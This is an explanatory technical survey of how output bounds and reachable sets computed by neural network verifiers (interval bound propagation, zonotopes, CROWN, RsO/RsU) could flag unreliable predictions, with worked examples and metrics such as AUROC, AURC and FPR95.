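# Output bounds and reachable sets as warning signs for unreliable neural network predictions

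## What output bounds are and why their width might signal doubt

A neural network normally returns one answer for each input. Output bounds give a lowest and a highest value for each output, which hold however the input, the weights or the network's internal values vary within a stated range. Researchers built the tools for computing these bounds mainly to prove safety properties, for example that no small change to an image can alter the class a network assigns to it. A smaller body of work uses the bounds as a warning sign. If slight changes to an input could change the output a lot, the prediction may deserve less trust, and computing the bounds doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

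Much of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier turns an input $x$, say the pixels of an image, into one number per class. These numbers are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the largest of these is the softmax confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67.

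Softmax confidence requires no extra computation, so it is the baseline that any other warning has to beat. But it depends on the logits at a single point, and small, carefully chosen changes to an input can make a network pick a wrong class with high confidence. This problem motivated *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018). Once a model is in use, the true label usually arrives late or never, so its users need a warning that works without labels.

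There are other, established ways to estimate a network's uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input many times, switching off randomly chosen neurons each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, and averages its predictions over that distribution. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty. In practice, all three methods use a limited number of alternative outputs, whereas output bounds cover infinitely many at once, usually including some that can never occur.

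### The reachable set

Write $f$ for the network and $I$ for a set of inputs. The reachable set is every output the network can produce from $I$:

$$O = \{ f(x) \mid x \in I \}.$$

The notation comes from Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), who proposed in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* using such sets to tell reliable from unreliable predictions on unlabelled inputs. They consider it infeasible to compute $O$ exactly even for tiny networks, so they approximate it. An over-approximation contains all of $O$, while an under-approximation lies inside it.

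If every point of an over-approximation favours the same class, no input in $I$ can change the prediction. An over-approximation that also contains points favouring another class doesn't show whether the prediction can change, because those points may be unreachable. But if any point of an under-approximation favours another class, some input in $I$ does change the prediction. The simplest under-approximation comes from sampling, which means running the network on random inputs from $I$ and collecting the outputs. Everett (2021) describes this method in the tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control*.

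Bounds on the logits give bounds on confidence. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0, which gives a confidence of 0.67, and each can move by at most 0.4. In the worst case they become 1.6, 1.4 and 0.4, so the predicted class stays the same but the confidence falls to 0.47. In the best case the confidence rises to 0.82. A second input with the same confidence might have a range of only 0.66 to 0.68, and softmax confidence alone would not distinguish the two. A warning can use the width of the range, or the worst-case gap between the top class and its nearest competitor.

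A network's weights can vary as well as its input, because rounding, numerical imprecision or hardware faults can make the deployed weights differ from the trained ones. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification tool that can compute reachable sets while weights and inputs vary together. In medical image reconstruction, intervals on the weights can be used to mark the parts of an image that may be wrong. The function itself can also vary. Given some labelled examples and a limit on how fast the true function can change, the set then contains every value that a function fitting the examples and staying within that limit could take at the new input. The set can also be a box around the values that hidden neurons take on the training data, with an alarm for any input that produces values outside it.

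The width of the bounds measures how sensitive the network is near one point if the input varies, but if the function varies, the width grows with the distance to the nearest labelled examples and depends little on any particular network.

### Intervals and zonotopes

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is about the cheapest way to compute output bounds. It carries a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. For an affine layer, which maps $x$ to $Wx + b$, Gowal and colleagues rewrite the limits as a midpoint and a radius:

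$$\mu = \frac{u + l}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{u - l}{2}, \qquad \mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every entry made non-negative. The new limits are $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$. The absolute value is where the pessimism enters, since it places each incoming value at whichever end of its range moves the sum furthest. The ReLU activation keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It never falls as its input rises, so the limits pass straight through it:

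$$l' = \max(0, l), \qquad u' = \max(0, u).$$

The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

IBP is fast because it treats every neuron separately, but this also discards all information about how neurons vary together. The resulting bounds often become too wide to be informative in deep networks, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026), a study of networks that decode images sent by radio.

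A zonotope keeps some of that information. It consists of a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ whose columns are direction vectors, each scaled by a coefficient between $-1$ and $1$. In the notation of *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024),

$$\langle c, G \rangle = \{\, c + G\beta \mid \beta \in [-1, 1]^q \,\}.$$

An affine map sends a zonotope to another zonotope with no loss at all:

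$$A\langle c, G\rangle + b = \langle Ac + b,\; AG \rangle.$$

The radius of each output's bounds is the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of $G$, and the width is twice the radius.

A small network shows the difference. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

Let $x_1$ lie in $[0.9, 1.1]$ and $x_2$ in $[0.4, 0.6]$. IBP puts $h_1$ in $[1.3, 1.7]$ and $h_2$ in $[0.3, 0.7]$. It then pairs the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, and the largest $h_1$ with the smallest $h_2$, which gives $[0.6, 1.4]$ for $y$. No input produces either pair, because each would require $x_1$ to be both $0.9$ and $1.1$. Both ReLUs receive only positive values here, so $y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, and the exact range is $[0.8, 1.2]$.

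The zonotope for the same inputs has centre $(1, 0.5)$ and directions $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$. After the first layer, the centre is $(1.5, 0.5)$ and the directions are $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, -0.1)$. The direction that came from $x_1$ moves both hidden neurons by the same amount, so it cancels when the last layer subtracts one from the other. The output therefore has centre 1 and a single direction of length 0.2, which is exactly $[0.8, 1.2]$.

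That exactness ends when the range of values entering a ReLU straddles zero. The ReLU then folds the zonotope into a shape that is generally not convex. An exact method has to cut this shape into pieces, as many as $2^n$ for a layer of $n$ neurons, and *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis* (2021) notes that time and memory grow exponentially with the width and number of layers. A common remedy is to enclose the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines. For inputs between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the upper line runs from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$ and the lower line passes through the origin. The gap between the lines adds one new direction to the zonotope.

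If the first input of the example ranges over $[0.4, 0.6]$ instead and the second keeps its range, $x_1 - x_2$ ranges from $-0.2$ to $0.2$, so the second ReLU is no longer linear over the input region. The exact range of $y$ is still $[0.8, 1.2]$, but the zonotope with its band gives $[0.7, 1.2]$ and IBP gives $[0.6, 1.2]$.

| Inputs | Exact width | Zonotope width | IBP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \in [0.9, 1.1]$, $x_2 \in [0.4, 0.6]$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
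| $x_1 \in [0.4, 0.6]$, $x_2 \in [0.4, 0.6]$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Measured by exact width, the network is equally sensitive at both inputs. But a warning based on zonotopes would rank the second input as more doubtful, while one based on IBP would rank the first as more doubtful. A computed width reflects both the model's sensitivity and the method's looseness, and no fixed correction can remove the looseness because it varies from input to input.

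Width might signal doubt because real inputs are noisy, but even an exact width would be an imperfect sign. If noise alone could move an input into another class, the measured input does not determine the class, and the network's choice is partly luck. Mistakes are also likely to cluster near the boundaries between classes. This reasoning is plausible but does not always hold. A network that returns the same logits for every input has reachable sets of width zero, yet it is wrong on most inputs. The link between width and error therefore needs testing on real mistakes, by checking how well width ranks wrong predictions above right ones.

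*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small example of the same trap. Its toy transformer had to find a repeated token using two attention heads, the components that select which parts of the input to draw on. Bounds on the attention showed that one head was much steadier than the other under small changes to the input, but the steadier head was useless. With that head removed, the model kept 100% accuracy under attack at all three perturbation sizes. Removing the more responsive head reduced accuracy to 90% at the two larger sizes.

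### How loose the bounds become

Looseness made up at most half of the width in the two-neuron example, but it can make up nearly all of it in deeper networks. Zhang and colleagues studied another toy transformer, which had 1,218 parameters and perfect accuracy on a two-class task. They sent small boxes of inputs through two encoder layers and averaged the width of the output bounds over five inputs. They compared IBP with polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the coefficients and so suit the multiplications inside attention. Their method adds constraints that always hold in a transformer, such as the fact that attention weights sum to one.

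| Method | Perturbation 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 63.8 | 72.1 | 76.1 | 76.5 |
| Polynomial zonotopes | 0.88 | 7.6 | 127.5 | 2,767 |
| Constrained polynomial zonotopes | 0.49 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 8.9 |

The IBP width grows by only a fifth while the perturbation grows tenfold, so it can hardly be measuring the model's response to its input. Polynomial zonotopes give much narrower bounds than IBP at the two smaller perturbations and much wider ones at the two larger. The constrained sets also enclose the true outputs, so at a perturbation of 0.1 the true width averages at most 8.9, and more than 99% of the 2,767 is overestimation. The model is tiny and there are only five inputs, so the exact figures matter less than the differences between methods on the same network.

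Bounds become even looser when a network is applied repeatedly. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, trained ordinary networks to predict the fill levels of two connected water tanks one time step ahead, then fed each output zonotope back in as the next input. They ran 60 sequences at each of two network depths and compared the enclosures with 2,000 sampled trajectories per sequence. With three layers, the enclosure grew from 1.3 to 4.3 times the size of the sampled set within 33 steps. With eight layers, the median size passed one million after eleven steps and reached about $10^{37}$ after thirty. Meanwhile, the sampled set shrank by more than four orders of magnitude as the tanks settled, so the growing bounds wrongly indicated that the possible fill levels were spreading out.

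The sets exceeded a size of 1,000 in 41 of the 60 eight-layer sequences but stayed below 10 in the other 19. Fingerhut and colleagues had simplified each zonotope to limit its number of directions, and they tested whether this caused the growth. Allowing ten times as many directions made the sets about ten times smaller after 20 steps, but it did not change the median step at which an enclosure became 100 times too large. Most uses of bounds as warnings involve a single pass through a network, where the overestimate is smaller. In a single pass on a function of one variable, zonotopes exceeded the sampled range by 8% with two layers and 38% with eight.

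How loose the bounds are also depends on how the network was trained. Gowal and colleagues included the IBP bounds in the training loss, so training tightened them. They report a verified error rate, the share of test images on which a method cannot prove that the class stays correct under every permitted change. For a network trained this way on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, IBP alone gave 8.21%, close to the 8.05% from an exact solver that needs far more computation.

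Training a network for tight bounds can make it less accurate. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a network with ordinary training misclassified 48.84% of unaltered images, while one trained for tight, provable bounds misclassified 84.04%. Comparing widths between networks is therefore a poor guide to which of them to trust. If width carries information about errors, that information must come from comparing different inputs to the same network.

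### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Tools that prove properties of networks are either incomplete or complete. Incomplete verifiers, such as IBP, compute an over-approximation and return a proof if it satisfies the property. Otherwise they return "unknown", even if the property is true. Complete verifiers, given enough time, return either a proof or a genuine counterexample.

Complete verification can be slow because even simple properties of ReLU networks lead to NP-complete problems, for which no one knows an efficient general method. Complete verifiers usually start from quickly computed incomplete bounds and divide the problem into cases wherever those bounds are inconclusive. In the example above, cutting the first range of $x_1$ into $k$ equal parts and running IBP on each reduces the overall width from 0.8 to $0.4 + 0.4/k$, which approaches the exact 0.4. But an MNIST image has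 784 pixels, and halving the range of every pixel once yields $2^{784}$ boxes, so practical tools have to be selective about what they split. One method that Everett reviews uses sampled outputs as a guide and doesn't split any piece whose bounds already lie within the sampled range. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes an intermediate kind of guarantee, in which a method tightens an over-approximation and an under-approximation until they meet, so a user who stops it early knows how much looseness remains.

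*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round of the annual competition for these tools. Whoever proposed a benchmark set the time limit for each query, and the limits could total at most six hours, enough for a hundred queries of 3.6 minutes each. The tools ran on machines with either a data-centre graphics card or 64 processor cores, and a query that ran out of time scored zero. Gowal and colleagues allowed their exact solver ten minutes per image on the small datasets and did not use it on ImageNet, where it was too slow. A warning meant to accompany every prediction has to be computed in closer to the time the prediction itself takes.

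Methods such as CROWN and α-CROWN lie between IBP and a complete search. CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and traces the lines back to the input. α-CROWN also tunes the slopes of the lower lines. Fingerhut and colleagues timed both on eight-layer networks with one input and a special monotone design. CROWN took 54 milliseconds, and its bounds exceeded the sampled range by 26%. α-CROWN's bounds came within 0.2% of that range but took 4.3 seconds to compute.

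Which inputs a warning system flags depends on the verifier it uses. Tumlin and colleagues let the weights in one layer of an MNIST classifier shift by up to 0.2% of their range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage, and tried to prove that the predicted class would not change. Their method succeeded on 69 of 100 test images, while an older method succeeded on 13 with the same network and shift. If every image without a proof triggered a warning, the first method would flag 31 images and the second 87. At least 56 of the second method's warnings would be due only to its looser bounds.

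## How flags are scored against errors and out-of-distribution inputs

A flag is a warning attached to a prediction when its score crosses a threshold. Before choosing a threshold, users need to know whether wrong predictions get more suspicious scores than right ones. The usual test, misclassification detection, uses labelled inputs that the model never saw in training. Researchers compute the score for every prediction without the labels, then use the labels to mark each prediction right or wrong and compare the two groups' scores. Computing the score doesn't require labels, so users can apply a score that does well to unlabelled inputs.

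A score with adjustable parts needs separate data for fitting and grading. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes warnings that combine several scores, using weights fitted on data from 3,080 patients. Grading used another 3,081 patients from the same collection and patients at other hospitals.

### Metrics for a ranking

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting as one half. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct predictions flagged as the threshold moves. Suppose a score ranks ten predictions from most to least suspicious, and the only two errors are 1st and 4th. The first error ranks above all eight correct predictions and the second ranks above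 six, so the errors rank higher in 14 of the 16 pairs and AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

The rule on ties matters for verifiers because they often return only a proof or no proof. A yes-or-no flag on the two most suspicious predictions would have an AUROC of only 0.69, mainly because it ties the second error with seven correct predictions.

FPR95 is the share of correct predictions flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the errors. With two errors, that means catching both, which takes four flags. Two of the four fall on correct predictions, so FPR95 is 2/8 = 25%. Some papers instead accept 95% of the good cases and report the share of bad cases that are also accepted. In the example, accepting all eight correct predictions also accepts the error in fourth place, so the same ranking scores 50% under this reversed convention.

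A system that may abstain needs a different summary, the risk-coverage curve. It plots selective risk, the error rate among the inputs the system answers, against coverage, the share of inputs it answers. With all ten predictions accepted, the error rate is 20%. Rejecting the most suspicious one lowers it to 11.1%. The next two rejections remove correct predictions, so the rate rises to 12.5% with eight accepted and 14.3% with seven. The fourth rejection removes the remaining error, so the rate falls to 0% with six accepted.

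AURC is the area under this curve. If $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ least suspicious of $N$ predictions,

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k.$$

The example's area is 0.058, where lower is better. The best possible order, with the errors 1st and 2nd, gives 0.031, and a random order averages 0.2. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) rescales the area so that the best order scores 0 and a random order scores 1. The example then scores 0.16.

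AURC penalises confident errors heavily. An error that the system accepts first counts in all ten averaged rates, including those with very small denominators, so it adds about 29 times as much to the total as an error accepted last. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls this excessive and proposes AUGRC, which divides the accepted errors by all $N$ predictions at every step and so reduces the ratio to 10. In the paper's comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching metrics substantially changed the rankings on five of the datasets.

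The choice between AURC and AUGRC can matter even when AUROC and accuracy are equal. If the two errors ranked 2nd and 3rd instead of 1st and 4th, AUROC would still be 0.875 and AUGRC would still be 0.05, but AURC would fall from 0.058 to 0.055. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (Pignet, Regniez and Klein, 2025) gives a formula for a risk-coverage area based only on accuracy and AUROC, and concludes that benchmarks using either measure would agree. The formula equals twice the AUGRC in large samples, so the conclusion holds for AUGRC but not for AURC as defined here.

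AUROC also ignores how many errors there are. A classifier that is wrong on half its inputs can have an AUROC of 1.0 if the score perfectly separates its errors from its correct predictions. This matters for output bounds because training a network for tight bounds can make it much less accurate, as Gowal and colleagues found on ImageNet. AURC and AUGRC get worse when a model makes more errors, so they are safer for comparing different networks.

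Softmax confidence is a strong baseline on these measures. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to 92.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Softmax confidence had an error AUROC of 0.923 on the 10,000 test images, compared with 0.822 for a score based on the distance between an image's internal features and the average for its predicted class. Adding that distance to softmax confidence and entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. The experiment covered only one network on one dataset.

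### What the test can establish

No score can identify every error if the labels are noisy. When experts are evenly split on how to label an image, the label in the test set can't be predicted from the image. A score can at best rank inputs by the probability that the network's prediction is wrong.

Pignet and colleagues prove that, in the limit of unlimited test data, a score reaches the highest possible AUROC if and only if it orders inputs by their true misclassification probability. AUROC compares only pairs with one error and one correct answer. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong on one input and a 10% chance on another. The chance that only the first is wrong is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that only the second is wrong is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so ranking the first as more suspicious is correct more often.

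Nobody observes these probabilities, since most test inputs have only one label. Pignet and colleagues therefore call AUROC a ground-truth-free metric, where "ground truth" means the probabilities. The test still requires ordinary labels.

They tested the theory on data where several people had labeled each item, using those labels to roughly estimate the true probabilities. Across many models, they compared AUROC with how well the score's ranking agreed with the ranking from the human estimate. The strength of the relationship depended on the dataset. The correlation was 0.996 on ImageNet photographs with extra annotations, 0.83 on a set of texts, and 0.65 on CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty human labels per image.

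The proof assumes two classes and test inputs from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover OOD inputs. The theorem also doesn't give the highest attainable AUROC for a particular dataset, so a score with an AUROC of 0.875 might be the best possible or might have plenty of room to improve. Small test sets add noise. In the ten-prediction example, moving one error up by one place changes AUROC by 0.06.

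All these metrics depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration adjusts confidence so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, but it can leave the order unchanged. Rabanser (2025) concludes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot fix a bad ranking.

### Intervals in regression

A regression model predicts a number, so its errors vary in size and don't divide naturally into right and wrong. One measure is error correlation, the correlation between the width of each prediction's interval and the absolute error $|y - \hat{y}|$. Work on medical images uses a performance-weighted version.

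Two other measures grade the intervals themselves. Let the interval for input $i$ run from $l_i$ to $u_i$, let $y_i$ be the true value, and let $R$ be the distance between the largest and smallest true values in the test set. The prediction interval coverage probability (PICP) and the prediction interval normalised average width (PINAW) are

$$\mathrm{PICP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,], \qquad \mathrm{PINAW} = \frac{1}{nR}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i - l_i).$$

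Coverage here means how often the interval contains the true value, whereas for a system that abstains it means the share of inputs answered. It is easy to perfect either coverage or PINAW, the normalized average width of the intervals, by making the other worse. Very wide intervals contain every true value, while intervals of zero width have a perfect PINAW but almost never contain the true value.

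Both numbers together still don't show whether a wide interval warns of a large error. Suppose the true values span 100 units, and a model is off by 2 on half the inputs and by 10 on the other half. The table compares several ways of drawing an interval around its predictions.

| Interval where the error is 2 | Interval where the error is 10 | PICP | PINAW | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
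| ±50 | ±50 | 100% | 1.00 | undefined |
| ±0 | ±0 | 0% | 0.00 | undefined |
| ±10 | ±10 | 100% | 0.20 | undefined |
| ±2 | ±10 | 100% | 0.12 | 1 |
| ±10 | ±2 | 50% | 0.12 | −1 |

The constant interval of ±10 has full coverage and a modest width, so it would look good in a conventional report of those two measures, but it can't distinguish any prediction from any other.

PICP can also be low for bounds that are mathematically sound. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes propagating a known range of inputs through a model from predicting how uncertain an output is. Propagation bounds only the model's outputs, so if the model is badly wrong throughout the range, the true value lies outside the bounds.

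### Errors and OOD inputs are different targets

The same metrics can measure OOD detection. Researchers mix familiar test inputs with inputs from another source, treat the latter as the cases to flag, and compute AUROC or FPR95. Work on proven confidence bounds adds a guaranteed AUROC, which holds even if someone alters the OOD inputs within stated limits. These OOD scores don't depend on whether the model's answers are right.

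*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but its label stays valid, as when a digit classifier trained on handwriting is given typed digits. A good model may well classify these correctly. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was not in the training data, so every label the model can choose is wrong. Models also make mistakes on familiar inputs.

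A score that detects OOD inputs perfectly can therefore be worse than random guessing at detecting errors. For example, a classifier might label ten noisy photographs correctly but mislabel two of ten ordinary ones. A score that ranks every noisy photograph above every ordinary one has an OOD AUROC of 1. Each error then ranks below ten correct predictions and above at most eight, so the error AUROC is at most 8/18, or 0.44.

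The ideal scores differ in theory too. As Paplhám and colleagues explain, the best possible OOD score is the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)},$$

which compares how common an input is in the new source with how common it is in the familiar one. The ratio contains no labels and no predictions, whereas the ideal score for errors is the probability of a wrong prediction.

To test whether the difference matters in practice, they also compared fourteen uncertainty methods on how well they identify regret, the part of a model's expected loss that the best possible predictor would avoid. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking of methods by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with their ranking by detection of similar OOD images, and 0.04 with the ranking for very different ones. Its correlation with the ranking for selective prediction, in which a model abstains to avoid errors, was 0.96.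 The regret and OOD rankings agreed more on a dataset of faces labelled with apparent ages, where the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. So OOD benchmarks can be a poor guide to which method will find errors, but how poor depends on the data.

Some individual scores also differ in how well they detect errors and OOD inputs. The energy score is a standard OOD score computed from the logits. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) found in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* that it separated right from wrong ImageNet predictions poorly, while softmax confidence separated them well. Conversely, in *MOOD* (2026), which covers the prediction of material properties, OOD detectors had an AUROC near chance on average, but for every detector reported, abstaining on the highest scores reduced the prediction error in more than half of the settings.

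A deployed system may need to catch both errors and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes giving each its own score and threshold, and accepting an input only if it passes both. With the best thresholds, this can't do worse than a single score, because using a single score is a special case of using two. The paper's risk measure counts every accepted OOD input as a failure. That suits images from unseen classes, but it also penalises a correct answer to a noisy photograph.

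### Is OOD detection a fair test of uncertainty?

Researchers often use OOD detection to test estimates of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to limited knowledge. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, explains that an input from a distribution the model has never seen is the prototypical case of ignorance. A good estimate should therefore be higher on such inputs.

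Li and colleagues argue that this confuses two questions. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits the input, while OOD detection is about where the input came from. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as a cat if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. An in-distribution photograph can also leave the model unsure if it contains several objects. When Li and colleagues used standard uncertainty scores to distinguish such ambiguous ImageNet photographs from OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

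As training data accumulates, a model's epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero, but inputs from other sources can still appear. Label uncertainty is therefore the wrong tool for finding OOD inputs. More importantly here, a method could estimate label uncertainty perfectly and still do badly on an OOD benchmark.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, accept the criticism as a caveat but argue that it applies less to their method. The method predicts a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions, which widens when few training examples lie near the input in the network's feature space. The set's size therefore responds directly to unfamiliarity. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.929 to 0.980 on four OOD datasets, the highest of the seven methods compared.

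The reply answers only part of the objection, and Löhr and colleagues don't claim to resolve the rest. A network learns features that help it tell its training classes apart, and these may not separate familiar inputs from new ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a score based on feature distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A credal set based on the same features would probably not widen much. OOD detection is still a sensible test for a method meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it is weak evidence that the method will find wrong answers.

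### Choosing a threshold

Even a score that ranks inputs well needs a threshold for flagging. The simplest rule bases the threshold on how many cases staff can review. If they can review 10%, the threshold is the score that only 10% of recent inputs exceed, which can be found without labels. Another rule limits false alarms by setting the threshold at the score that 5% of ordinary inputs exceed. This requires no examples of errors or OOD inputs, but it will flag about one ordinary input in twenty. The share of flags that are real errors also depends on how common errors are.

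A system that flags every prediction not proven stable needs no score threshold, but someone still has to choose how far the input or weights may vary. None of these rules gives the error rate among accepted predictions. In the ten-prediction example, a limit of two flags would leave one of the eight accepted answers wrong (12.5%), and the user wouldn't know this without labels.

A small labelled set can fill this gap. Gogulapati counted the errors that each candidate threshold let through on labelled images, computed an upper confidence limit on the true error rate, and accepted the threshold only if this limit was below the target. With 1,000 labelled images, a target of 5% and entropy as the score, 84.82% of test images were accepted, and 2.05% of those were misclassified.

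The guarantee requires a lot of labelled data because it has to hold for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size at once. Even a threshold that lets through no errors must accept at least 171 labelled images to qualify at the 5% target, whereas 59 would be enough for a single threshold fixed in advance. With only 250 labelled images, no threshold on the feature-distance score qualified.

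Huang, Liao and colleagues use known mistakes more directly. Their method, Conformal Labeling, compares each new prediction's uncertainty with that of labelled examples the model got wrong, and accepts the prediction if its uncertainty is unusually low by comparison. The cut-off also depends on the model's error rate in the labelled set. On difficult mathematics problems with a target error rate of 5%, the accepted answers had an error rate of 4.72%, compared with 11.32% for a competing method. Both guarantees require future inputs to come from the same source as the labelled ones, so neither covers OOD inputs.

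## Reachable sets that separate reliable from unreliable predictions

Kopetzki and Günnemann score a prediction by how far the predicted class's logit stays ahead of the others when the input changes slightly. They take a small region around the input, approximate the set of logits the network can produce from it, and find the point in that set where the predicted class's lead over another class is smallest. If that lead is below a threshold, they treat the prediction as unreliable. They use labels only to choose the threshold.

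They give two algorithms for approximating the set. RsO computes an over-approximation, and RsU computes an under-approximation. Both apply to ReLU networks and start from a zonotope centred on the input.

### Passing a set through the ReLUs

Affine layers map zonotopes to zonotopes exactly, so both algorithms approximate only at the ReLUs. They cut the zonotope into pieces, one for each combination of positive and negative coordinates. The ReLU is linear within each piece, but the piece is usually not a zonotope. RsO replaces each piece with a zonotope that contains it, and RsU with one that fits inside it. In both cases the new zonotope has a shifted centre and keeps the old directions, shortened where possible.

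With a single direction, the cut is exact. For example, a set might have centre $(1, 0.2)$ and direction $(0.3, 0.4)$, scaled by a coefficient $\beta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The second coordinate, $0.2 + 0.4\beta$, changes sign at $\beta = -0.5$, so the positive piece has centre $(1.075, 0.3)$ and direction $(0.225, 0.3)$. The other piece has centre $(0.775, -0.1)$ and direction $(0.075, 0.1)$. The ReLU sets its second coordinate to zero, which changes the centre to $(0.775, 0)$ and the direction to $(0.075, 0)$, and the next layer receives both pieces.

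With several directions, RsU has to choose how much of each to keep. It scales direction $g_i$ by $\alpha_i$, moves the centre by $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$, and solves

$$\max \sum_i \alpha_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1, \quad |\delta_i| \le 1 - \alpha_i,$$

with the further condition that the new zonotope stays on the correct side of zero in every coordinate. The limit on $\delta_i$ keeps the result inside the original set, since no point can then use more than the full length of any direction.

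The two-neuron network from the first section shows how much of the output range this under-approximation can miss. In its second case, the values entering the ReLUs form a zonotope with centre $(1, 0)$ and directions $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, -0.1)$. For each of the two pieces, the scaling factors can add up to at most 1, and one solution halves both directions. After the final subtraction, the pieces give outputs in $[0.8, 1.0]$ and $[0.9, 1.1]$. Together they cover $[0.8, 1.1]$, which misses the top quarter of the exact range, $[0.8, 1.2]$.

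The number of pieces can double with every neuron whose range crosses zero, although many combinations of active and inactive neurons never occur. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) describes a network with two inputs and 40 ReLUs in which only 829 of the $2^{40}$ combinations were possible.

Kopetzki and Günnemann let the user set two limits. The first, $A$, caps how many pieces one zonotope may produce in one layer. If the ranges of the individual neurons indicate more than $A$ pieces, RsO encloses the zonotope in a box and keeps the non-negative part, much as IBP would, instead of cutting it. The second limit, $B$, caps the total number of zonotopes. If there are more than $B$, RsO keeps the $B - 1$ largest and merges the rest into one box. RsU drops the smallest pieces when either limit is exceeded. The result is still an under-approximation because any subset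 of an under-approximation is one too.

Shortening directions also keeps their number constant, whereas enclosing a ReLU between two parallel lines adds a new direction for each neuron whose input range crosses zero. The boxes are the exception because they need one direction per neuron.

Exact computation became impractical even on a small problem. Kopetzki and Günnemann compared their algorithms with the method of *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017), which computes every piece of the reachable set exactly. The network classified iris flowers from four measurements, using one hidden layer of four neurons. For perturbations up to 0.01, the exact method took about 15 milliseconds per flower and RsO took about half a millisecond. At 0.02, the exact method had not finished after three days, while RsO took 0.58 milliseconds and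 RsU took 2.4 milliseconds.

### The smallest gap between two logits

Let $a$ be the predicted class and $b$ another class. A zonotope in logit space has a centre $c$ and directions $g_i$, so the gap between the two logits at any of its points is

$$c_a - c_b + \sum_i \beta_i \,(g_{i,a} - g_{i,b}).$$

The gap is smallest when every coefficient $\beta_i$ is $1$ or $-1$, whichever makes its term negative. This gives the score

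$$s_b = c_a - c_b - \sum_i |g_{i,a} - g_{i,b}|.$$

If the approximation consists of several zonotopes, the score is the lowest value among them.

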